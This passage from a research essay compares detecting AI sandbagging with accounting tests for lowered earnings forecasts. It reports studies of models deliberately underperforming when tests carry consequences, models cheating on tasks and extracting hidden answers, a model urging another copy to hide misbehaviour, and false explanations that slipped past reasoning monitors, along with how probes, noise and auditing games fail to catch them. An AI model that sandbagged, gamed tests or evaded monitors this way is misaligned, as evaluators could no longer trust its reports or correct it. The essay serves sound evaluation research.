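Summerfield and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, raised this objection against research on AI scheming in general. They compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers reported remarkable conversations until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his sessions with a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim, and that Nim often produced strings of signs for food until he got some.

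Similarly, a model that underperforms after reading a prompt about underperformance may only be responding to a cue. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do when told to (capability) and what it tends to do otherwise (propensity). The founding experiment on sandbagging established a capability. Apollo's test comes closer to propensity because nobody told the model to fail, but the prompt gave it both a goal and a reason to protect that goal.

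One reply is that the capability alone is dangerous if the worry is a dishonest developer, who could order the model to underperform. Apollo also compared the model's scores with and without the warning, a kind of control that the ape researchers lacked. And its prompt described a real situation, since developers publish policies under which a high score can delay a release. A future model might learn of those policies in training and underperform without the warning.

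*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also reports that cues about consequences can lower a model's performance even if nobody has trained the model to deceive. But the researchers had to supply the cues, and the effect depended on the task. On coding tasks, models stated an intention to underperform but then wrote correct code.

### When the model believes the stakes

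A model may also behave well in a test because it doesn't believe the prompt. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues examined this in *Propensities Please* (2026) with Kimi K2.6, a large open model. They gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note that the questions stood in for a test of dangerous capabilities. According to the note, evaluators would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research.

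Kimi sandbagged on 43 percent of questions with the note and never without it. After the researchers trained the model on invented documents that described the test as real and consequential, it sandbagged on 96 percent of questions with the note and still never without it.

The model's reasoning suggests why. Before the extra training, it doubted the note about half the time and nearly always answered honestly when it did, but it nearly always sandbagged when it accepted the note. A prompt-only test can therefore understate how much a model would sandbag if it believed the stakes were real.

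This is a well-controlled result about a model that researchers had set up to misbehave. Haroen and colleagues used system prompts telling their models to pursue hidden goals and conceal them, because they had first tested 13 open models and found none that faked good behaviour without such prompts. When these models faced threats such as decommissioning, most either declined to misbehave for reasons of honesty or misbehaved while knowing that it was a test. The objection of Summerfield and colleagues therefore still has force on the question of propensity.

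Theorists have asked when deliberate underperformance would benefit a system. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) treats an evaluation as a series of tasks. On each task, the system decides how much ability to show, knowing that evaluators may shut it down if it seems too dangerous. An evaluator could then ask whether a sequence of successes and failures is more probable from a weak system or from one protecting itself. Nobody had tried this on real models when the psychologist Jon-Paul Cacioli reviewed detection methods in 2026.

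### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues tested whether skilled people could catch a sandbagging model. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on what.

Two of the five models were sandbaggers, which the red team had trained to do badly unless a hidden trigger appeared in the input. To prove that the ability was still there, a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the trigger on at least one test. The other three models were honest and had to perform within 5 points of the originals the red team had made them from. But the red team could give any model odd habits to attract suspicion.

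In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It could also compare each model with a small one it knew to be honest. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The table gives the probability the blue team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
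|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, when calling every model honest would have got three right. It even named Cedar as the only model that should be deployed. The rules may have made its judgements look more confident than they were, because winning required at least 90 percent confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50 percent for each honest model.

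Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. Yew was a copy of the trusted small model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team expected more from a bigger model, so it found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the same kind of analysis had identified one of two sandbagging models and flagged no honest ones.

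### One correct demonstration

Training helped most. For each test it tried, the blue team took one correct solution written by a stronger model and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose above the level the hidden trigger would have unlocked, and the blue team changed its mind about Cedar. It also became less suspicious of Maple. But it still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train Yew or try the method on Oak's hacking test.

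The researchers ran the missing check on Oak after the game. One demonstration raised its score on the hacking test by about 35 percentage points, although Oak had been hiding only 13. Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, as did the trusted small model on a reasoning test. Most models rose to nearly 100 percent at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. The blue team also kept whichever training stage gave the largest gain, so some of each gain was probably luck, as with the best of 27 variants on a leaderboard.

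A gain after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, but the method is still useful. Suppose a model scores 40 against a danger threshold of 50, then 65 after training on one solution. The evaluator can't tell how much of the 25-point gain was hidden ability and how much the model learned. When choosing safeguards, the evaluator can use 65 as the more cautious estimate. The split between hidden and learned ability matters if the evaluator wants to accuse the developer of cheating. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers use this training to remove any sandbagging but not rely on it to identify the culprits.

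The training demonstrations need to come from the kind of task being tested. Demonstrations from other tasks exposed Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but would not reliably expose a model that sandbagged on only one kind of task. Evaluators also need a correct solution to show the model, which they may not have for the hardest tasks. A model that underperforms because of a trained trigger may be easier to unlock than one pursuing its own goal. The researchers had only ten models across both games and one blue team, so they could not estimate how often any of these methods would fail.

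### Scoring worse than a guesser

Psychologists use a different method for people who may be faking an impairment, which is to give them multiple-choice questions. Someone who knows none of the answers will score about what random guessing would, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

If each of *n* questions has a probability *p* of a lucky correct answer, the probability of getting exactly *k* right is

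P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from *n*. Take 20 questions with two options each, so that *p* is one half and a guesser gets about 10 right. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. The number with four or fewer right is

1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196

Someone guessing at random would score this low only about 6 times in 1,000, so such a score is strong evidence of deliberate failure. An ordinary score is only weak evidence of honest effort, because most people who fake an impairment don't score below chance.

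*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried the method on three small open models. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so a guesser would get about 50 right per subject. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6.7, so a guesser would get 30 or fewer right only about once in 1,000 attempts.

Cacioli told the three models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. None scored significantly below chance in any subject. Llama-3-8B had the lowest score, answering 78 of 500 law questions correctly (15.6 percent). Despite the instruction, the other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, gave most of the same answers as before.

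Llama did get worse, but by favouring certain letters. It answered E or F 58 percent of the time, regardless of which answer was correct. If the correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always answers E gets about 10 percent right, the same as random guessing. On physics questions where E was correct, Llama's accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was supposed to be failing.

To score below chance, a model has to identify the right answer and avoid it, which an instruction to underperform doesn't require. When Cacioli instead asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy in economics dropped to 2.4 percent and Phi's to 3 percent. Both models could avoid right answers, but the instruction to underperform had not made them do so. Llama stayed at or above chance even when asked for the option least likely to be correct.

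A preference for certain letters could be a warning sign. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, reordered the answer options to check whether the model was reacting to their content. Llama chose E about half the time in both orders. In the new order, it got 72 percent of questions right when the answer was E and 4 percent when it was A, compared with 38 percent overall when it was not sandbagging.

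When the answer options were reordered, Llama gave the same letter to the same question only 37 percent of the time, short of the 50 percent Cacioli had set in advance to confirm the predicted preference. The pattern also comes from one small model given an explicit instruction, and nobody knows how often harmless prompts produce it. A more capable model could choose convincing wrong answers without favouring any letter.

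### Adding noise and reading activations

Evaluators have more options if the developer gives them access to the model's weights or internal activity. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights. Noise usually makes a model worse, but Cacioli explains that in a sandbagging model it can disrupt whatever is suppressing an ability while leaving much of that ability intact. For instance, noise might lower an honest model's score from 60 to 55 percent but raise a sandbagging model's score from 30 to 45 percent.

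After their game, Taylor and colleagues tried a related method, adding noise to the models' activations, the numbers passed between a model's layers. They judged that with great effort it might have come close to matching training on one demonstration, but that it would also have raised suspicion about honest models. Noise may improve a score because the original test drew out the model's ability poorly, so the improvement could indicate weak elicitation as much as sandbagging. The researchers also knew by then which models were sandbagging, so their success is weaker evidence than a result from the game itself.

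A probe is a simple statistical classifier trained to recognize a pattern in a model's activations. The blue team trained probes on activations from models told to make statements as an honest or a dishonest character, then checked whether the "dishonest" pattern appeared during tests. The probes gave clearly higher readings for Cedar across many tests, and the readings fell when the hidden trigger unlocked its ability. The probes were arguably the best method available in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

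There was some reason to doubt the probes. They also reacted to double negatives, one of the habits the red team had given Baobab and Oak, and they did not detect Oak's sandbagging. They made Maple look suspicious because the blue team had compared its readings with too few ordinary conversations. The effect disappeared when the comparison set was larger. The rules had also barred the red team from training its models directly against probes, though a determined developer could do so.

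*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes perform differently across models and struggle to generalize from one kind of deception to another. Researchers can also change activations instead of only reading them. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) restored hidden abilities in small models by copying in the activations that a password would have produced. This shows where the ability was blocked, but an outside evaluator who doesn't know the password can't use the method.

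### What METR found in GPT-5's reasoning

An evaluator can also search a model's chain of thought for plans to underperform. METR did this in 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating, which suggests that it could detect at least some kinds of misbehaviour.

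The conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" from METR. The answers made METR more confident that the test scores and the reasoning were not misleading. Outsiders had no obvious way to check those answers. METR also said that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint. The hint often changed the answer, but the models mentioned relying on it only 20 to 30 percent of the time. In METR's experiments, however, when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text nearly always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice the clue's use.

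How well reading a model's reasoning detects sandbagging may therefore depend on how much thought the sandbagging takes. A model that has to work out which score would trigger a delay, and how to stay below it, will probably leave traces. A model like Cedar, trained to fail under certain conditions, doesn't need to reason about it. Models that do reason about it can also hide that they are doing so. Cacioli cites a 2025 study in which leading models gave false explanations for their poor performance and escaped monitors that read their reasoning 16 to 36 percent of the time.

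### Current models

Developers now look for sandbagging in their own models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another of its models grade 1,000 test transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusal or deliberate inaccuracy, according to an online summary titled *Sandbagging*. Of these, 597 came from biology tests of a variant trained only to be helpful, because refusals on those tests could otherwise be mistaken for inability. Anthropic later reported that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had found no sandbagging, and it reported the same for Claude Mythos 5.1.

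These findings make crude or frequent sandbagging less likely. They are weaker evidence against a model that fails convincingly, because the blue team in the auditing game also read transcripts with AI help and found nothing suspicious in the ones from Cedar.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI said that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", as Transformer reported. OpenAI added that the evidence of Astra's ability to evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. Its other evaluations suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. But in a revision to the card, OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

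Most of the misconduct that evaluators have seen raises scores. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR measures models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete with a 50% success rate. It estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

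Neither figure was a reliable measure of ability. A model that cheats on a task it could have done honestly will seem weaker than it is under the stricter count, even though it was trying to score high. METR instead judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR found the visible cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI had shared internal incidents with METR and had avoided training the model on the content of its chain of thought, since such training might have taught it to conceal its intentions. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and the incidents OpenAI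 reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR said evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't give them, to tell a better-behaved model from one that hides its faults better.

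## Applying the earnings tests to AI

Accounting researchers used published forecasts, profits and share trades to look for lowered forecasts, without anything like the deep access that METR wants for evaluators of AI models. Their four tests could in principle be applied to AI developers. Nobody seems to have tried this, so the AI versions described here are proposals.

| Earnings test | AI data it would need | Do the data exist? | What could mislead it |
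|---|---|---|---|
| Break in the distribution | Scores on danger tests, with a numerical threshold for each | Few; most decisions rest on judgement | Early-warning levels, revised thresholds |
| Expected forecast | The model's other scores, its training compute or a public trend | Yes for popular benchmarks, much less for danger tests | Specialized models, different test setups |
| Path of forecasts | Dated forecasts of a particular model's results | A few, mostly about the best model from any developer | Real news before the release |
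| Incentive | Dates of share sales, funding rounds and releases | Partly | Developers choose the dates |

### Near misses under a danger threshold

Interference with earnings forecasts leaves too few companies reporting earnings just below the forecast. AI models are meant to stay below a danger threshold, so the suspicious gap would be just above it, with a cluster of models just below.

To look for that gap, a researcher needs scores and thresholds on the same scale. OpenAI's "High" level refers to "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That description has no numerical cutoff, so a researcher can't measure how far a model fell short of it.

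More evidence is available for Google. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. This met Google's alert threshold, which warns that a model may be nearing the critical level, but Google judged that the model had not reached that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had earlier met the alert threshold without being judged to have reached the critical level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro later did the same, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. These four results look like the cluster the test is designed to find, but a well-placed alert threshold would produce the same pattern because it is meant to warn early.

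Even with comparable numbers, the sample would be too small. In the invented sample of 10,000 company-quarters, the gap just below the forecast gave a z of about −11. Suppose that a gap of the same proportions lies just above a danger threshold, but that there are only 40 threshold decisions. The interval just above the threshold would hold 2.4 models on average, and its two neighbours would average 3.8. The standard error is √(2.4 + 7.6 ÷ 4), or about 2.1, so

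z = (2.4 − 3.8) ÷ 2.1 ≈ −0.7

Chance alone produces a value this low about one time in four. Since z grows with the square root of the sample size, it would take about 350 decisions for z to average −2, and about 700 for it to reach −2 four times in five. The Gemini 3 Pro report covers seven critical levels in five domains, and the model reached none of those levels. Pooling developers and years would add decisions, but decisions about successive models are not independent when the same staff judge them against the same threshold.

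A few dozen decisions could reveal only blatant avoidance. If eight of the 40 were close to a threshold and honest results were equally likely to fall on either side, at least seven would fall below it by chance 3.5 percent of the time, and at least five would do so 36 percent of the time. METR's figure of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's indicators was just below the threshold of 2, but a single result cannot show that results cluster there.

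Honest practice can also distort the pattern in both directions. After a model crosses a threshold and gets new safeguards, its developer has less reason to measure later models against that threshold, so scores above it are missing from the record. But Google applies safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, and OpenAI said it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in one of its newer models. Such caution adds borderline models to those counted as having crossed.

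More data is available on targets, such as the previous best score on a benchmark. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects 2,604 public scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks. A researcher could check whether new models beat the previous best score by a tiny margin suspiciously often. But developers choose which benchmarks to advertise, and would naturally favour those where they had just taken the lead.

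### Predicting one score from the others

The same scores suit the second test better. Matsumoto estimated what analysts would have forecast without guidance. The equivalent for AI is to estimate what a model should score on a danger test, given its scores elsewhere, and then calculate

shortfall = predicted score − reported score

Zeng and Papailiopoulos, at Microsoft Research, built a suitable predictor, although they aimed to avoid the cost of running every benchmark. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences between models. One tracks general ability. The other separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web searches towards the other. To predict a missing score, the method starts from the average, adjusts for the model's strength and the benchmark's difficulty, and adds a correction for how the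 model does on that kind of task.

When the researchers hid known scores and predicted them, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the true scores. They also predicted the scores of 27 models using only earlier models' results and a few of each model's own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known result, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

An evaluator could predict a model's danger-test scores from its scores on advertised benchmarks, where the developer wants it to do well. Some predictions miss by far more than the median error, so the median is a poor guide to how large a shortfall would be suspicious. The range that should contain 90 percent of true scores was 27 points wide, so a score would have to be about 14 points below the prediction to fall outside it. The range for 95 percent was 35 points wide, which requires a shortfall of about 18 points.

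Suppose a danger threshold is 50, and a model with a predicted score of 60 scores 48. The 12-point shortfall would let the developer avoid the new safeguards, but it is too small to distinguish from ordinary prediction error. Even a 14-point shortfall is weak evidence of a dishonest score if the evaluator has checked many scores. If predictions are too high as often as they are too low, about 5 percent of honest scores, or two in every 40, will fall that far short.

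Several danger tests together would be more informative than one. With nine tests and independent errors, an average shortfall of about 5 points would be as unusual as one of 14 points on a single test. But nine biology tests probably share many of the same errors. Danger tests also tend to have few published scores. On benchmarks where Zeng and Papailiopoulos used five other models' scores, the range covering 80 percent of true scores was 32 points wide, compared with 23 when they used 20.

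A real shortfall can have innocent causes. The software used to run a test can change the score by more than 5 points. The developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, or may have tuned the model to the advertised benchmarks, which would make the prediction too high. Comparing a score with its prediction also misses a model that scores low throughout, like Cedar in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, because its other low scores lower the prediction.

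### Expectations from compute and public trends

Training compute could be used to predict a model's score without relying on its other scores. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a curve to smaller models and extends it to a larger one. The forecasts were useful when the largest of the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. At that point the error levelled off at about 10 percent of the logarithm of the success rate, which is 3 or 4 percentage points for a model that succeeds half the time.

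That is more precise than the predictor based on other scores, but the work covers models fresh from their main training run, and later training can change what a model does on a test. Outsiders also often lack the inputs, as only 25 of the 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection had a published size. A developer, or an auditor it gives access to, could use this method more easily than an outsider.

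The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a prediction from public data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If α is 2 and the model's capability is 0.5 above the difficulty, it should score 73 percent.

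The formula explained an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. Some of the remaining variation comes from specialization. Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on an image benchmark, where Gemini models did better than expected. An honest Claude model would therefore look suspicious on a danger test that requires reading images.

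The amount of elicitation also matters. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across different settings. Apollo Research made separate forecasts for agents with low and high elicitation. An evaluator who compares a prediction based on best-effort elicitation with a dangerous-capability test run on ordinary settings will find a shortfall even if nobody intended one.

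A simpler approach is to extend the trend in the best models' scores. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. But trends change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress clearly sped up around the time in 2024 when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. A trend fitted to that faster period would make a return to the earlier pace look like underperformance.

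METR's time horizons are easier to interpret, but they are imprecise for recent models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The result would therefore have fallen clearly short of a prediction only if the prediction exceeded 66 hours, more than five times the estimate.

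A very large shortfall can have an innocent explanation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons predicted from the index with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported for AI in their own work, at an 80 percent success rate. The predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than benchmark tasks. A test that flagged every large shortfall would have flagged both companies.

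### Dated forecasts of AI results

The path test needs an early forecast, a late one and a result. Wall Street analysts produce such forecasts for thousands of companies. For AI, a few prediction markets and some individuals publish forecasts.

Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a market on one such result. The median forecast implied by its odds rose from about 172 to about 174 during trading, the opposite of a walk-down. However, the market concerns the best model from any developer, so no single company's guidance would explain a change. FutureSearch's forecast for Gemini 4 did concern one company's model, but it predicted the release date, not the scores.

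Cotra's forecasts show how quickly expectations can move without guidance. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she expected more than 100 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours. METR had introduced new and harder tasks by then, so the forecasts and the result aren't quite comparable. Taken at face value, though, the forecast went from slightly too low to far too high, which would count as a walk-up in the earnings data.

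A proper path test would need forecasters to predict a named model's scores on a fixed list of tests twice, perhaps 90 days before its release and again one day before, while someone recorded what the developer said in between. Companies' quarters end on known dates, but AI developers often don't announce release dates in advance, so forecasters would have to update their predictions regularly.

Mechanical forecasts would make a useful comparison because a developer's remarks cannot lower them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six methods on past data, using inputs such as compute, release date and performance on other benchmarks. Suppose such a method predicts a score of 70 throughout, while human forecasters lower their prediction from 72 to 63 after a developer plays down its model. If the model then scored 70,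 that would suggest the remarks had misled the human forecasters, though it would not show that the developer meant to mislead them.

### Share sales, funding rounds and releases

The incentive test is to check whether suspicious results are more common when someone gains from them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions Anthropic's stock-market listing. The listing should make this easier to study, because insiders at listed American companies have to report their trades. Researchers could then check whether forecasts of Anthropic's revenue and profit show the pattern that Richardson and colleagues found elsewhere.

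A developer about to sell shares has a stronger reason than usual to avoid a finding that its model is dangerous, because that would delay the release. If the developer is holding back effort on danger tests, the gap between predicted and reported danger scores should therefore widen before the sale.

Testing this would take more releases than exist. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, a 90 percent range 27 points wide means a standard deviation of about 8 points. If shortfalls were 5 points larger before share sales, a researcher with one danger test per release would need about 42 releases before share sales and 42 at other times to detect the difference four times in five. That total of 84 is as many models as Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected from the whole industry.

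Timing is another problem because developers choose when to raise money and may do so after a good result. Good scores would then cluster before funding rounds even if the developer reported everything honestly. Events also overlap, as in November 2026, when Anthropic's listing, a new model and METR's study of its acceleration came within weeks of each other. Any of these could have caused a change in the company's scores or statements.

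A better design would follow Jacob and Jorgensen, who compared a company's official financial year with other periods of four quarters. An evaluator could write 2,000 equally difficult biology questions and assign them at random to an official danger test and an ordinary science benchmark. For a model that answers about 70 percent of the questions correctly, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points between the two tests. The comparison needs only one model, though the evaluator would have to separate refusals from wrong answers. It would detect underperformance only if the model or its developer could tell which test had consequences.

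### Where the parallel breaks

There are few AI developers. The 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection came from 13 providers, and four of those (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba) supplied 54. One developer's habits could therefore look like an industry-wide pattern, and removing that developer might leave a researcher with too little data.

The tests also keep changing. Google retired several of its hacking evaluations because they added little to the one it kept. It also revised its framework, calling the new version better calibrated to real-world harm. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the old version, but Gemini 3 Pro fell short under the new one. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added another tier of capability levels. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a popular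 mathematics benchmark, at 40 percent or more. Each correction may be justified, but it breaks the series of comparable results that a researcher would need.

AI has no agreed unit like earnings per share. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets six questions out of ten right isn't 50 percent better at mathematics than someone who gets four. Under the index's formula, going from 95 to 97 percent on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 50 to 63. A system that falls a few points short of a target near the top of the scale can therefore need much more capability to reach it.

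The index avoids this problem only by creating its own unit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with METR's measure, which uses hours of human work and is easier to interpret but can't combine as many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that Anthropic's internal version of the index relies mostly on the company's own tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

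AI developers have ceilings to stay under as well as targets to reach, so a low score can help or hurt them. Before seeing the scores, a researcher would have to decide whether the developer had a motive to score high or low, because otherwise either result could count as suspicious.

Listed companies also have to report their profits, whether good or bad. AI developers can withhold evidence, as Anthropic did with most of the evidence METR found most informative, and a missing score would not show up as a shortfall in an outsider's test.

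## Rules that limit the evaluated party's influence

The law requires listed companies to publish their profits. Between 2000 and 2002, American regulators and lawmakers also barred companies from giving analysts private hints and made it riskier to manipulate the accounts. Research on how companies responded is useful for judging the rules that might restrain AI developers.

### The ban on private hints

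Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Regulation FD, took effect on 23 October 2000. A company that gives important unpublished information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it must also give that information to the public. The company must do so at the same time if it shared the information on purpose, or within about a day if it shared it by accident.

In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, said it wanted the rule because favoured investors were profiting at other people's expense and companies could use information to reward friendly analysts. The SEC cited reports that some companies shut critical analysts out of calls and meetings that others could attend.

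The rule covers the conversations managers use to walk down analysts' forecasts. A manager who privately tells an analyst, or only hints, that earnings will be above, below or even in line with forecasts has probably broken it. Companies may still lower forecasts in public, and may give analysts minor details to piece together.

A case against AT&T shows what a breach can look like. According to the SEC (2022), AT&T learned in March 2016 that weak smartphone sales would leave its quarterly revenue below analysts' estimates for the third time in a row. Three of its investor-relations executives allegedly telephoned analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal sales figures. The analysts cut their forecasts, and AT&T beat the new consensus. The law firm Goodwin (2021) reports the SEC's claim that revenue would otherwise have been $1 billion below the consensus, when in fact it was $100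 million above. In billions of dollars, the earlier equation becomes

forecast error = revision + surprise

−1.0 = −1.1 + 0.1

AT&T denied the charges in 2021. In 2022 it settled them for $6.25 million, then the largest penalty under the rule, without admitting or denying them. The SEC had internal documents to support its case, whereas the statistical tests for lowered forecasts have no such evidence. The SEC objected to AT&T giving the figures to only some people and did not claim they were false. If AT&T had published the figures, analysts might have made the same cuts, and the company could have beaten the consensus legally.

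### Forecasts before and after the ban

*Earnings Guidance after Regulation FD* (Feldman, Lazer and Livnat, 2003) found that more managers were giving earnings guidance to the public instead of to selected analysts. *Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information* (Bailey, Li and colleagues, 2003) found that companies made more voluntary disclosures, but that analysts disagreed more and seemed to find it harder to forecast beyond the current quarter.

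Researchers disagree about whether forecasts became less accurate. *Who is Afraid of Reg Fd*, which covers nearly ten years of forecasts, reports that accuracy fell, especially for early forecasts and those for smaller companies. Kellogg Insight describes a study by Partha Mohanram and Shyam Sunder that found no such decline.

*An Examination of the Differential Impact of Regulation FD* (2006) reports that analysts who had been more accurate before the rule became less accurate after it, while those who had been less accurate improved. Working for a large broker or having long experience of a company no longer explained which analysts did better. This suggests that some analysts had owed their accuracy to private hints, although analysts who had merely been lucky would also have fallen back towards the average.

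The rule took effect as the boom in technology shares was collapsing, and the collapse alone could have made profits harder to forecast. The rule did not end walk-downs, which Teoh and colleagues found almost as often from 2001 to 2006 as in the late 1990s. The published ranges that Ciconte and colleagues studied became too low only after 2001.

### Less accounting, more guidance

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made manipulating the accounts riskier but did not restrict guidance. *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World* (Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2007) compares the years before the accounting scandals with the years after, using data from 1987 to mid-2006. It treats the six quarters from mid-2001 to the end of 2002 separately because most of the scandals and the new law fell within them. In the table, a profit equal to the forecast counts as a beat.

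| | Before the scandals | After the scandals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra return for a beat of one cent or less | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Extra return for a larger beat | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| Share of beats that needed favourable accounting | 47.3% | 42.8% |
| Share of beats that needed a lowered forecast | 8.0% | 10.9% |

To find beats that needed favourable accounting, the researchers estimated the unusual accounting adjustments in each company's profit and checked whether the company would have missed the forecast without them. To find beats that needed guidance, they predicted the forecast from past profits, as Matsumoto had done, and checked whether the company would have missed that prediction. They left out share returns, which public guidance can distort.

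Both methods are rough, so the 47 percent is not a count of companies that manipulated their accounts. The changes between the two periods are more informative, since similar errors probably affect both. In every 100 beats, about 4.5 fewer needed favourable accounting and 2.9 more needed a lowered forecast. Some, but not all, of the conduct seems to have shifted from favourable accounting to lowered forecasts. The share of beats that needed neither rose from 48 to 52 percent, and narrow beats became rarer than expected from the earlier trend.

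Managers still had a reason to guide forecasts down after the reward for narrowly beating them disappeared, because missing by a cent or less was still associated with a lower return. The return was 3.9 percent lower, compared with 6.0 percent lower before the scandals.

The evidence for this shift is not conclusive. Koh and colleagues cite a working paper by Bartov and Cohen (2006), which found that guidance had declined along with accounting manipulation, while changes made to the business itself to improve reported profit were as common as before. Koh and colleagues had only 14 quarters of data from after the scandals, and they warn that the earlier fall in share prices may explain part of what they found. Still, managers had good reason to switch, because auditors were checking the accounts more closely and nobody audited forecasts.

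An AI developer has more ways to influence its evaluation than a company manager does. A developer that can't move a threshold may still be able to choose an easier test or withhold the result. Anyone assessing a rule for AI therefore needs to check what the rule still allows the developer to do.

### Fixing the threshold and the prediction first

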